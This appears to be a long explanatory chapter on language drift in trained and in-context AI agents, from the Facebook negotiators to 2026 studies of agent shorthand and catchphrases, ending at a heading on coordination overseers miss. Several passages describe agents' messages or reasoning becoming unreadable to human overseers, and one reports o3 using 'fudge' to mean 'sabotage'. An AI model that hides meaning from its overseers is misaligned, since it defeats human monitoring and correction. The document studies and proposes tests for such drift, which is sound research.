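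Suppose the speaker sees a red or a blue ball and can say "red" or "blue", and the listener has to fetch a ball of the same colour.

| Agents | When the ball is red | When the ball is blue | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use English | Speaker says "red", listener fetches red | Speaker says "blue", listener fetches blue | 1 |
| Both swap the words | Speaker says "blue", listener fetches red | Speaker says "red", listener fetches blue | 1 |
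| Only the speaker swaps | Speaker says "blue", listener fetches blue | Speaker says "red", listener fetches red | 0 |

The pair that swaps the words earns the same reward as the pair that speaks English, but a person reading its messages will be wrong about the colour every time. With ten colours and ten words, 3,628,800 codes earn the full reward, and only one of them is English. A pair can settle on any of these meanings for its words, just as a group in the naming game could settle on any name for an object.

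Two agents can communicate without using words in the same way. Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Self-play for Data Efficient Language Acquisition*, trained pairs of agents from scratch to describe objects by colour, style and shape. The pairs picked the right object more than 96% of the time, yet "blue" referred to different things depending on which agent was speaking. The agents also never learned to tell the shapes apart, because colour and style were nearly always enough to identify the object.

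Agents that already speak English have some protection, because a speaker that swaps words alone loses its reward. Let s be the chance that the speaker uses the swapped word, and l the chance that the listener reads a word in the swapped way. The expected reward is

R = s · l + (1 − s) · (1 − l)

As s rises, the reward changes at the rate 2l − 1. If the listener misreads colours 10% of the time, the rate is −0.8, and training pushes the speaker back towards English. If the listener misreads them 60% of the time, the rate is +0.2, so swapping increases the speaker's reward. Training then also pushes a listener that is still learning to misread the words more consistently. Drift in meaning should therefore start with words that the listener understood badly at first, and a listener that knows English well and never changes should keep the speaker using words with their English meanings.

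### The training objective and the penalty

Many of these experiments use a method called policy gradient. The policy π_θ(m | x) is the probability that a model with weights θ sends message m when it sees x. Training looks for the weights with the highest expected reward:

J(θ) = E[ R(x, m) ], with m drawn from π_θ(· | x)

The program samples many messages and moves the weights in the direction

∇J(θ) = E[ (R(x, m) − b) · ∇ log π_θ(m | x) ]

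where b is the average reward. Messages that earned more than average become more likely, and the others become less likely. Nothing in the formula refers to English.

A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from a language model π₀ whose weights stay fixed:

J_β(θ) = E[ R(x, m) ] − β · KL( π_θ ‖ π₀ )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Dongre and colleagues used to measure drift in customer conversations, and β is the weight of the penalty. A simpler version adds β · log π₀(m) to the reward, so messages that are more probable as English score higher.

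How well this protects meaning depends on π₀'s input. A model of English that receives no information about the ball gives "the ball is red" and "the ball is blue" the same probability. The table applies the simpler version to a red ball, with β = 0.1 and invented probabilities. In every row the listener responds to the message by fetching the red ball, which earns 1 point before the adjustment.

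| Message | Probability if π₀ cannot see the ball | Total | Probability if π₀ can see it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the ball is red" | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| "the ball is blue" | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.0002 | 0.15 |
| "red red ball" | 0.00001 | −0.15 | 0.00001 | −0.15 |

Both models discourage "red red ball", but only the one that receives the picture discourages the swap. That model has to distinguish correct descriptions from incorrect ones. Developers can train one for simple pictures, but for an agent that negotiates contracts they would need a model that can check whether a message describes the terms correctly.

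### The Facebook negotiators

The best-known case of language drift comes from a Facebook project on bargaining. For *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 negotiations in which two people divided a few books, hats and balls that each valued differently. The researchers trained a small neural network to imitate these people. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. They then had it practise against another model and rewarded it according to the value of the deals it reached.

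When both models learned from these rewards, their messages stopped resembling human language. *Deal of No Deal?*, Mike Lewis's slides for a talk on the project, show one agent writing "balls have zero to me to me to me", with "to me" repeated many more times, and the other answering "you i everything else".

The researchers kept the partner as a fixed model that imitated people, and gave the learning agent one update on human dialogues after every four updates from reward. With these changes, the agent stayed close to human language. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts what people write, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86.

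Their paper and Facebook's engineering blog both reported the divergence in June 2017. By the end of July, newspapers were claiming that Facebook had shut the bots down because it was frightened by their secret language. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) quotes the Sun's question "Are machines taking over?" Mike Lewis told Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." The team had stopped some runs because it wanted bots that could talk to people, and then changed the training. The Independent reported that the company had shut down the chats, but added that the researchers had not panicked.

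The program produced garbled messages because it optimised exactly what the researchers asked for. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, said, "There was no reward to sticking to English language." The Register rejected the alarm over the messages but wrongly blamed them on a software bug.

It is less clear how much the messages meant. Batra said an agent might repeat a word five times to ask for five items, but this was a hypothetical example. The published exchange omits the items' values and the final deal, so it cannot show whether the number of "to me"s carried information. The researchers could have tested this by changing the number of repetitions and checking whether the other agent claimed different items.

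The agent's English stayed intact, but it did not become better at negotiating with people. Against the fixed imitator, it averaged 7.1 points out of 10, compared with 5.4 for an agent trained only to imitate. Against people, it averaged 4.3, compared with 4.7 for the imitation-only agent, mainly because it reached a deal in 67% of negotiations instead of 77%. It had learned to bargain with a partner that gives in more easily than people do.

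### Translation through English

To measure drift precisely, researchers need a correct version of each message to compare it with. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) therefore used translation. One model translated French into English, and a second translated that English into German. Both were first trained on translated TED talks, then trained together on picture captions. The first model's reward was the log-probability that the second assigned to the correct German caption. The researchers used the correct English captions only to measure drift.

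They scored both languages with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

| Further training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the English-to-German model learns | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both learn, no constraint | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both learn, with a bonus for probable English | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Both learn, with that bonus and one for matching the picture | 23.7 | 27.9 |

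Without constraints, the English score fell by more than half. For "an old man wearing a black jacket is looking on the table", the first model wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table table table table table table", from which the second model still produced the German word for "man". One pair used "punk" for "child" in 15 of 35 captions. No training text connected the two words, so this meaning must have developed while the agents were trained together. "Punk" was probably rare in the TED talks, so the second model may have learned little about what it meant, which would have left the word especially open to a new meaning.

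The drift brought little benefit. When only the second model learned and the English could not change, the pair still made about three-quarters of the improvement in German. The constrained pairs also translated better than the unconstrained one. Part of that advantage may come from the extra English text and pictures used to impose the constraints, but the result shows that a pair can improve at its task while keeping its messages readable.

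The bonus for probable English made the model overuse common tokens, especially quotation marks, which are frequent in most English text but rare in captions. Adding a reward for matching the English to the picture corrected much of this, and Lee and colleagues then saw no swaps like "punk" for "child". The English score in the last row still remained below its starting level. The method also needs a picture, or some equivalent, for everything the agents discuss, and few workplace messages come with one.

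### A true sentence that misleads

In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) divide language drift into three kinds and propose a measure for each. Structural drift is a loss of fluency and grammar, measured by how improbable a message is to a language model that cannot see the picture being described. Semantic drift is a loss of literal truth, measured by how improbable the message is to a model that can see the picture. In pragmatic drift, the speaker relies on an interpretation that a person would not share, which they estimate by comparing how often the trained listener and a human listener understand the speaker.

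In one study, a speaker described one of two similar cartoon scenes so that a listener could pick it out. The speaker and listener learned together in most runs. The researchers then showed the speaker's messages to people.

| Speaker | Success with its training partner | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward alone, with no English | 98% | 50% |
| Learned to caption pictures, with no reward | 77% | 78% |
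| Captioner with further training from reward | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a divergence penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Fixed captioner, with a second model choosing among 20 captions | 83% | 86% |

People did no better than chance when they relied on captions from the most successful pair of agents. Reward training without a penalty turned the captioner's sentences into strings such as "it is camping camping". With the penalty, it wrote "mike is sitting on the tent", which is grammatical but false. The penalty in this experiment came from a model with access to the scene, so it should have discouraged false captions as well as bad grammar. It reduced both kinds of drift, but people still understood the captioner less often than before the reward training.

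The approach in the last row worked best with people because reward could change only which caption the system chose, not the captioner itself. However, it depends on a useful message being among the 20 candidates. That is likely for a captioner describing a cartoon, but Lazaridou and colleagues expect poor results from a more general language model whose suggestions might not fit the situation at all.

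Pragmatic drift can also occur when the speaker only chooses among good sentences. In another test, the speaker had to choose from captions that people had written for the right picture, so every message was fluent and true. When the reward trained only the listener and the speaker's choice of caption, people picked the right picture 92% of the time and the trained listener 88%. When the reward also changed how both agents processed pictures, the listener rose to 96% and people fell to 88%. In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. The trained listener still picked the right one, perhaps because the two agents had come to use the sentence for a yellow hat or a darker image.

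If each figure rests on 400 human judgements, as the main ones do, chance could almost explain the four-point fall among people. The hat example therefore matters because it shows what such a private understanding looks like, in a message that would pass both a grammar check and a fact check.

Training speakers with a fixed listener, which had been trained beforehand on informative human captions, gave mixed results. People's success rose from 69% to 75% with the penalised speaker but fell from 71% to 68% with a speaker that learned captioning and the game at the same time.

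### Going back to human examples

Facebook's team had combined self-play with training on human dialogues. *On the Interaction between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) tested how best to combine the two. Its agents described either abstract objects with six properties or photographs, each of which a listener had to pick out from a set of ten. The researchers measured how well a listener understood an expert speaker of the target language, which was an artificial code for the objects and English for the photographs.

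Agents needed far fewer examples if they imitated them before self-play than if they first invented a language in self-play. Inventing a language is also hard, because if the speaker babbles and the listener ignores it, neither gains by changing its behaviour alone. Even a successful invented language interferes with later teaching. Suppose two agents have come to call red things "blue", blue things "green" and green things "red". If a teacher then corrects only the word for red things, the agents use "red" for both red and green things. If the teacher had taught that word before self-play, the agents would only have had to assign the two remaining words.

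With the photographs, agents that imitated human examples only at the start and then switched entirely to self-play did much worse than agents that kept alternating between the two. Most rounds of self-play reduced the listener's understanding of English, but the next round of imitation more than made up for the loss. Keeping the speaker fixed during self-play helped slightly. However, each game round had only one message, and the agents used just 100 English words. The method also needs human examples of the task itself, and Lowe and colleagues did not test whether general training on large amounts of text could replace them.

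In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) present a method that needs no further human examples. They copy the current agent, the student, to make a teacher, and briefly train the teacher on reward. The student then imitates the teacher's messages for a limited number of steps and becomes the starting point for the next teacher. The limit is meant to filter out odd, inconsistent habits, which are harder to pick up in a short time than regular patterns.

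In the French–English–German game, ordinary joint training raised the German score by 11.3 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. With seeded iterated learning, German rose by 12.6 points and English did not fall. Mixing in human examples could preserve English slightly better, but the settings that did so scored 0.9 to 3.6 points lower in German than seeded iterated learning. These experiments and those by Lowe and colleagues replaced policy gradient with a method that passes corrections from the listener back through the message to the speaker, so the drift does not come from one particular training algorithm.

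The filter has to keep running, because when Lu and colleagues stopped it and continued with ordinary joint training, the English score dropped sharply while the German score kept rising. The method also improved fluency more than meaning. The messages became more probable as English, but software that used them to find the matching picture was no more accurate than before, and rare words still drifted. A consistent swap of "red" and "blue" might also pass through the filter if successive teachers repeated it, because the swap is a regular pattern.

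### Reasoning as a message to oneself

All these agents were tiny by current standards, but the same kind of reward now shapes the chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes before its answer. Developers commonly reward a model for a correct final answer, regardless of what it wrote beforehand. The chain of thought then works like a speaker's message, and the same model is the listener when it produces the answer. Because speaker and listener share their weights, they always learn together.

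The resulting text can be hard to read. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) quotes reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5 that includes the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions." It also cites Jose (2025), who found that deleting unreadable passages from models' reasoning considerably reduced performance, which suggests that the models were using them. DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese. Its developers used a penalty to make its text more readable, but this somewhat reduced its performance. Bilingual people also mix languages, though, and still understand each other. Words can also change meaning. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI's o3 consistently used "fudge" in its reasoning to mean "sabotage", much as Lee and colleagues' agents used "punk" for "child".

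In Sullivan and Koller's experiments, rewarding correct answers caused more drift than imitation when the original model could not already produce the reasoning a task required. Training runs that began with the same model and data also drifted in different ways, so a second model trained on the same tasks might be unable to read the first one's reasoning.

They also offer mathematical proofs. If P is the distribution of human reasoning and answers to a question x, they define a model's drift as

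LD(π) = E[ KL( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ]

They prove that training only on the reward for answers sets no upper limit on drift, while training to imitate a fixed body of text does set one. The Lewis game leaves language unconstrained in the same way. This result shows that unlimited drift is possible, but not that it will happen. More worryingly, they also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can reach. They conclude that developers may be unable to keep the most capable models' reasoning readable without making the models worse.

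The theorem does not establish this, because the definition also counts better answers as drift. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and a model reasons in exactly the same words but is right 99% of the time. Its drift is 0.14. With 99.9% accuracy the drift is 0.37, and with 99.9999% it is 1.06. It grows without limit as the errors disappear, even though the reasoning remains ordinary English.

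Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can be entirely in the answers. They reply that on problems most people get wrong, a model that gives correct answers after typical human reasoning must have changed what that reasoning means. But if one person in a thousand finds a clear and correct argument, a model could learn to write that argument every time. Its output would then be far from typical human behaviour but still perfectly readable. They also accept that the theorem does not establish how much drift a useful level of performance requires.

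Some experimental evidence suggests that the conflict is at least partly avoidable. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested whether a model's answer really depended on its reasoning and whether an outside checker could reach the same answer from that reasoning. Rewarding correct answers did not ensure either. Training the model to imitate a small set of good examples beforehand improved both substantially, consistent with Lowe and colleagues' finding. Adding a reward for these two properties also improved them without reducing accuracy.

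### Which of the old premises still hold

When developers reward agents only for completing a task, the reward still doesn't depend directly on wording. For their language to drift, the agents must also be able to adapt to each other, as copies that share weights can, or two models that a company trains together. An agent that mostly deals with other companies' fixed models is more like the speaker with a fixed listener, and would lose reward if it invented its own words.

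Current models start with much better English than the older agents did. Lee and colleagues' translators had learned from a collection of talks and could easily slide into "table table table". In a current model, the meanings of "red" and "blue" are firmly established, so two agents could completely swap them only after a long period of misunderstanding. Drift now seems more likely where English leaves room for interpretation, such as in new technical terms, vague sentences and references to earlier work. "Mike has a hat" is closer to this kind of drift than the Facebook transcript is.

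The pressure on message length has also changed. Lee and colleagues' agents wrote ever longer messages, because repetition was not penalised, until the researchers imposed a limit. For current agents, each token often adds expense or delay. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that when sending messages is expensive or slow, joint training favours sending only the distinctions the partner needs, whether or not these match human categories. Training under this pressure would tend to produce terse messages instead of repetitive ones.

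There is still little direct evidence from language-model agents trained together. *Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) lists language drift as a risk of training on reward and suggests familiar precautions, such as freezing some of the model's layers or adding a divergence penalty. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists hypotheses about how agents' messages change during training. Two are that agents increasingly offer specific concessions in return for specific commitments, and that they propose more non-aggression pacts in formal treaty language. If these are right, the agents changed what they said, but their messages remained easy to read. Another hypothesis, labelled "Foreign Language Diplomacy", would be closer to the drift in the older experiments.

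*Verifiable Semantics* proposes testing for drift by showing agents the same events and checking whether they apply a term the same way. Agents then use only the terms that pass, and repeat the test periodically. This reduced disagreement by 72–96% in simulations and by 51% with fine-tuned language models. But two agents that had both swapped "red" and "blue" would agree on every event and pass. To catch drift that could mislead human readers, the test would have to include a person, or a model known to use words as people do.

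Developers could run a similar check during joint training by regularly replacing one agent with a copy saved before the training began. If the pair's success fell, the remaining agent would have come to depend on something the replaced agent had learned. That might be a private meaning or a better way of doing the task, so developers would also need to give the old copy a plain-English explanation of each message and see whether its performance recovered. A human reader should take the same test, because a language model might decode messages that a person cannot.

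## Shorthand and slang that appear without training

Even when no weights are being updated, agents can also start writing in ways that outsiders struggle to read. In September 2026, two research groups published examples of this in-context drift, and news outlets reported that AI agents had invented a secret language, as in Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026). The phrase "secret language" covers at least four kinds of writing, which are hard to read for different reasons.

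### Four kinds of "secret language"

An abbreviation shortens words the reader already knows. Shorthand counts as abbreviation if someone who knows the subject, but not the conversation, can write it out in full. If one of the agents buying laptops writes "3 qts recd, all <$900", a purchasing manager new to the conversation can probably expand it to "three quotes received, all under $900".

A codebook gives signs meanings that nobody could work out from the signs themselves. If the agents have agreed that "K7" means "reject this offer because a quote is missing", the manager has to find the message where they agreed on it. A list of all the codes would let the manager read those signs, but not a new one such as "K8".

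In a local metaphor, ordinary words have a meaning that only the group knows. After losing a laptop to a rainstorm, the agents might write that a purchase "needs an umbrella" when they want an extended warranty. A manager reading this would know every word but could still order the wrong thing. A test for local metaphors should ask an outsider both what the sentence means and what the agents will do next.

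A new grammar is a set of rules for combining signs. Suppose the agents write a letter for the supplier, a number for the laptop and a "^" for each extra year of warranty. Anyone who has learned these rules can read "C9^^", even if no agent has written it before. A group has a grammar only if its members can understand new combinations like this. For the grammar to be new, its rules must also differ from those of English. Writing "rd bl" for "red ball" is only an abbreviation, because it keeps the English word order.

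None of these has to be an attempt to hide anything. Baronchelli points out that nobody has shown that the agents in the study by the company Emergence conceal their conversations on purpose. Showing that would take further evidence, such as agents writing plainly only when they expect a person to read their messages.

### An alien patient

*GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform for studying how agents' languages change under controlled conditions. Its main scenario involves a Veyru, a cube-shaped alien that emits sounds and colours and has fallen dangerously ill on Earth. Three of the researchers describe the two roles in a Schmidt Sciences post, *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026). A stranger is with the patient but knows nothing about Veyru medicine. A doctor on the phone knows the medicine but has to rely on the stranger's account of the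 symptoms and of how the Veyru responds to each treatment. If they take too long to communicate, the patient gets worse.

The platform also includes a game called Spot the Differences. In its usual form, each player sees one of two nearly identical pictures, and the players find the differences by describing what they see. Like the medical task, the game requires agents to share information that only one of them has and to talk about the same few things repeatedly.

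*AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents began in plain English. Several rounds later, one instruction had shrunk from a full sentence to "@D8fB", and the other agent still understood it and acted on it. Nobody had told the agents to encode their messages.

Five characters can be enough because the agents need to distinguish so few things. If "@" is always the same and each of the other four characters can be any letter or digit, with capitals counted separately, there are

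62⁴ = 14,776,336

possible messages. That is probably far more than the number of instructions a doctor needs for one kind of patient. An English sentence is longer mainly because its words also have to work for strangers who might be discussing anything.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that agents developed a new language only if they were under pressure to communicate efficiently, ran on strong models, and had a "postmortem" between rounds, in which they could discuss the last round and agree on conventions.

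The postmortem probably matters because inventing a sign is risky while the patient is getting worse. In the game with the red and blue balls, a speaker who alone changed a word's meaning lost the reward, which discouraged drift from English. In a postmortem, both agents can switch to a new sign together and explain it in as many words as they like.

Once a language existed, new agents could learn it just by seeing it in use, and they took an active part in learning it. Even weaker models that could not have invented a language could learn one. A company therefore could not rely on cheap, simple models to keep its agents' messages readable if those models worked with a stronger one that had already developed a shorthand.

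Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that current models have the potential for cumulative cultural evolution, in which a group keeps and builds on inventions its members pass on to each other. The weaker models' success is good evidence that models can pass inventions on. If a later group made up entirely of newcomers improved the language beyond what its inventors achieved, that would be evidence that models can also build on them.

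### A language or encoded English?

Whether "@D8fB" belongs to a language depends on whether its parts have meanings of their own. The whole string might be a single entry in a codebook, or "D8" might stand for a treatment and "fB" for the place to apply it.

Suppose every instruction for the cube-shaped patient combines one of six faces, one of five treatments and one of four strengths, giving 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 possible instructions. A codebook needs an entry for each of them. A compositional language, in which the meaning of a message depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined, needs only 6 + 5 + 4 = 15 signs and a rule for their order.

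| | Codebook | Compositional language |
|---|---|---|
| Signs to learn | 120 | 15 |
| Instructions understood after seeing 96 of them | 96 | 120, if the 96 include every sign |
| Effect of changing one character | Usually a different or meaningless entry | A change in one part of the instruction |

*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017) used a test of this kind on agents trained by reward. The agents learned from 80% of the possible objects and then had to communicate about the remaining 20%. They could solve the training game almost perfectly without a compositional language. With a large enough vocabulary, for example, one agent ignored the other's questions and gave every object its own symbol. The researchers had to restrict the agents step by step to move them towards separate words for properties such as shape and colour.

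By contrast, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues describe their agents' languages as compositional and morphologically productive, which makes them more than lists of agreed codes. Speakers of a morphologically productive language can make new words from existing pieces, as English speakers did when they added "-able" to "email".

Compositionality does not completely rule out encoded English, because English is compositional too. If agents shortened every English word in a consistent way and kept the words in order, the result would also be compositional and hard for people to read. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues report that the languages depart from the models' English habits, but a string of abbreviations would too.

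A translation test could help settle the question. Researchers could give a person a dictionary of the signs and their English equivalents, but no rules for combining the signs. If the person could then read new messages, the agents would be writing a compressed form of English. If the person recognised every sign but still misunderstood the messages, some of the meaning would have to lie in rules that English doesn't have, such as repeating a sign to reverse an instruction.

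Even a set of new rules would be a language only in a narrow sense. A code for treating a Veyru may have no way to express a joke, a doubt or a question about last week. Similarly, chemists can't use chemical formulas to arrange a meeting, even though formulas have parts and rules, and a chemist can read one for a substance nobody has made.

### What repeated learning does to a vocabulary

Earlier studies gave models artificial languages to start from. In *Searching for Structure* (2024), models learned one whose words had no meaningful parts, then used it in a referential game, where one player describes an object and the other tries to identify it. The words gradually developed some internal structure, and two models could use them to communicate successfully.

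The researchers also passed the languages from one generation of models to the next. This made the languages easier to learn, but it could produce degenerate vocabularies, in which one word stands for several things. A language with one word for everything would be the easiest to learn but useless in the game. Agents that treat a patient have a strong reason to avoid such ambiguity, because a sign that could mean two treatments will sometimes lead to the wrong one.

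A later series of referential games compared pairs of people, pairs of models and mixed pairs. All three kinds of pair developed vocabularies that worked. The vocabularies of model pairs differed subtly from those of human pairs, but the vocabularies of mixed pairs were closer to the human ones. A human partner may therefore keep a new vocabulary readable by having to use it. The conversations in *GlossoGen* would lack this protection because every player is a model.

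### Catchphrases in eight towns

The second study published in September came from Emergence, the company where Akkil and colleagues built the simulated towns. *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (Fernández de Lis, 2026) reports that the study ran eight new towns in parallel for 16 days, each with ten agents. Seven towns used one model each, and the eighth used a mixture. Nobody instructed the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for doing so.

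Several expressions spread widely anyway. The last column of the table divides the number of uses by ten agents and 16 days.

| Expression | Where it was used | Meaning | Uses | Uses per agent per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the ledger remembers" | Among agents that learned it from a neighbour | Your past actions will count against you | about 5,000 | 31 |
| "cold read" | Mixed town | An independent check that settles a dispute | 1,472 | 9 |
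| "name-first" | Claude town | Taking responsibility for a claim by putting your name to it | 1,065 | 7 |
| "clean null" | GPT town | A confirmed absence of any signal, which counts as evidence | 863 | 5 |

In one town, agents also called independent reviewers "cold hands". One agent would introduce an expression, others would adopt it, and soon all of them used it without explanation, as Baronchelli describes. Some expressions became patterns for new ones. "Cold hands" and "cold read" both use "cold" for someone who comes to a question without prior involvement, but English already uses the word this way, as when an actor does a cold reading of a script they haven't seen before.

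These are mostly local metaphors and jargon, and they are fairly easy to understand once explained. The researchers could not understand other messages, including "mouthless action-change" and "True Kintsugi". (Kintsugi is the Japanese craft of mending broken pottery with gold.) The share of messages they could not understand approached 55% in the Gemini town. It was about 50% in the GPT town, over 40% in the Claude town and 20% in the DeepSeek town. In the Qwen and Mistral towns, it stayed below 5% almost throughout. The Grok town collapsed on the fourth day.

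SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) quotes Tony Thorne, who directs an archive of slang and new language at King's College London. The transcripts reminded Thorne of James Joyce's difficult novel *Finnegans Wake* and of the Irish writer Flann O'Brien. Thorne heard a mixture of "poetic language, technical language and standard metaphor". All three are ways of using English, so the description fits an odd style better than a new grammar. Baronchelli similarly describes some messages as compressed, some as relying on shared metaphors, and some as using technical terms that did not clearly refer to anything.

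The number of messages that count as unreadable depends on the reader. Another sentence the researchers couldn't understand was "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted". Demurrage can mean a charge on money that its owner leaves unspent, so one guess is that nobody can avoid the tax if the town taxes idle credits and everyone remembers who has paid. An economist who had followed the town's debates might have understood the sentence and just found it pretentious. An outsider reading a hospital's internal messages would also fail to understand many of them. The most useful baseline would be the share of messages that an outsider can't understand from a human team that has worked together for 16 days.

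Some of the messages may also have meant nothing. One could test this, as with the Facebook negotiators' repetitions of "to me", by replacing an obscure phrase such as "mouthless action-change" with another strange phrase. If the other agents acted no differently, the original phrase probably carried no information.

### Why a phrase spreads

Pressure for efficiency explains "@D8fB" well but does little to explain "the ledger remembers". Adding the phrase makes a message longer, and neighbouring agents that have heard it thirty times in a day already know that their actions are on record. SmarterArticles compares the phrase's later use to a stamp.

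A better explanation is the same feedback that produces loops in shorter conversations, with the agents' diaries carrying a phrase from one day to the next. A phrase that suits many occasions is more likely to catch on because agents have more chances to repeat it. For example, almost any message about money, promises or crime can end with a reminder that the ledger remembers.

The two explanations predict different patterns of use. An expression that agents use to save effort should get shorter, replace a longer explanation and appear mainly when its meaning matters. A catchphrase that spreads because each use prompts more can stay the same length and turn up where it adds nothing. "Cold read" could be an effort-saving expression, since it replaces a description of a whole procedure. Researchers could test this by replacing each expression with its plain meaning in the agents' memories and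 counting how often the agents went back to the short form.

The totals do not show how far a phrase spread, because one agent could account for most of 5,000 uses. A better measure would be how many agents used the phrase in a new conversation before anyone else had mentioned it.

SmarterArticles attributes the ledger phrase, the most popular expression in the study, to an agent running on a Mistral model. If this agent lived in the all-Mistral town, the phrase came from one of the two most readable towns. A phrase can become very common and still be clear, so the number of new expressions is a poor measure of how hard a group is to understand.

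### Differences between models, and mixing them

The towns' results did not consistently match the models' capabilities. *GlossoGen* found that only strong models invented new languages, but the least readable town ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, from Google's faster and cheaper line, while the Qwen 3.7 Max town stayed readable. Habits of style may matter more. A model that already tends to write compressed aphorisms, as GPT-5.2 did when its copies told each other that "Grades are local", needs to change only a little to become hard to follow.

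Emergence ran each town only once, so even the large gap between Gemini and Qwen could reflect an accident of the first few days. The thousands of messages in each town do not make up for this, because the ten agents read and imitate each other. One agent with a mannered style could have influenced the other nine, so a town is much closer to one observation than to ten. Researchers would learn more about Gemini by running three more towns than by running the first one for another month.

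The mixed town shows that a new expression can become common in a group whose members run on different models. This is unsurprising for an expression like "cold read", which is made of English words that every model knows. Mixing may even favour such expressions. Two copies of one model can rely on shared associations, so they may understand an obscure image, but an agent with unfamiliar partners does better with a phrase whose meaning can be partly guessed from its words. However, models can also pick up each other's habits, as Sonnet 4.5 and Grok did when they built a covenant around the invented colour "synchroil". One mixed town is not enough to establish which effect is stronger.

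### New rules in plain English

Agents can also develop elaborate new behaviours while their messages remain readable. *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that had to share a computer. Each agent had to rebuild a program using only the finished program and its documentation. Running the program was the only way to learn what it did, but only one agent could use the computer at a time, and each had its own deadline.

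The agents therefore negotiated over whose turn was next. Each agent stated the position and length of time it wanted and bid credits from a limited budget. They then gave their reasons, could send private messages to one another, and voted on the final order. After each task, each agent wrote a report on what had happened, including its negotiations, and carried it into the next task.

Kumar and colleagues analysed more than 1,500 records of individual tasks from eight models. Although the prompt told agents to decide the order mainly by the bids, they developed lasting rules of their own, based on returning favours, keeping a good reputation and following precedent. One agent gave up first place despite its higher bid, citing a principle of letting agents with urgent deadlines go first. Another kept an earlier promise to its own disadvantage and wrote that "a commitment that only holds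 when it's free isn't a commitment". Some agents formed coalitions that favoured their members over others with equally good claims.

These rules appeared mainly in newer, more capable models and depended on memory that carried over between tasks. Older and lighter models relied on simple conventions such as letting the shortest job go first.

The messages that Kumar and colleagues quote are easy for any English reader to follow. A few contain mild jargon, such as a plan to "bank the goodwill" for a later turn, but nothing resembles "@D8fB". Researchers tend to quote messages that make a behaviour clear, so these examples are not a random sample. Kumar and colleagues also had a language model propose the first list of behaviours from the records, and it might have overlooked tactics that agents expressed obscurely. Still, the agents could negotiate at length and remember past deals using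 ordinary English.

One possible reason is that Kumar and colleagues did not count negotiation time towards the agents' deadlines, so a long message took no time away from an agent's task. The agents had capable models, memory and a chance to reflect, much like those treating the Veyru, but they were under no pressure to be brief. An agent that wants to hold its partner to a deal also has good reason to spell out the terms, because a vague phrase gives the partner room to reinterpret them. Counting negotiation time towards the deadlines would test this directly. If the same agents then abbreviated their offers but still wrote out their promises, both explanations would be right.

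### When to expect shorthand

Efficient shorthand has costs as well as benefits. Let L be the cost of sending the full message, s the cost of the short form, d the one-off cost of agreeing on it, q the chance that the partner misunderstands it and r the cost of clearing up a misunderstanding. Over n uses, the short form pays off if

n · (L − s − q · r) > d

Suppose the full message has 150 characters and the code has 5. Agreeing on the code takes 550 characters, and one use in ten causes a misunderstanding that takes 450 characters to sort out. Each use then saves 150 − 5 − 45 = 100 characters on average, so the code becomes worthwhile from the sixth use. If the agents can agree on it in a postmortem without any penalty, it is worthwhile from the first. If message length doesn't matter at all, as was nearly the case in *SCARCE*, the code only adds a risk of misunderstanding and is never worthwhile.

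The formula also explains why the savings vary so much between tasks. *EcoLANG* (Mou, Qian and colleagues, 2025) deliberately developed a more concise language for agents in social simulations, using a process modelled on natural selection. This cut token use by just over 20% without making the simulations less accurate. That is a much smaller reduction than shortening a sentence to five characters. Agents in a simulated society discuss many subjects, so few of their messages recur often enough to be worth replacing with a code.

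Developers sometimes ask for shorthand. *When LLMs Develop Languages* describes a method in which several agents invent compact notations for reasoning that people need not be able to read. The method keeps the notations that lead to correct answers with fewer tokens. This is useful for reducing costs, but it is little evidence of whether agents would develop such notations unprompted. *GlossoGen* is stronger evidence because no one told its agents to invent them.

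Poor memory raises d when agents forget their agreements and have to make them again, and raises q when they misremember them. In signalling games between language models, agents that could see only recent messages lost track of their codes as the vocabulary grew, while agents with a private notebook coordinated more reliably. Changing partners often has a similar effect to forgetting, but the effect is smaller when newcomers can learn a code by watching others use it.

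Two agents that make a single purchase of twenty laptops would have little reason to develop shorthand. They might if they dealt with the same forty suppliers every day, paid for every token and reviewed their work together each evening. Their company could make this less likely by leaving the cost of messages between agents out of their performance targets, or by regularly having a person take over one side of the conversation.

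Catchphrases develop much more readily than shorthand. They take little effort to adopt and don't have to save words, so any group that talks for weeks and keeps a record of its conversations will probably develop some. Removing the pressure to be brief would not prevent them and might even give agents more room to repeat them.

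## Coordination that human overseers miss

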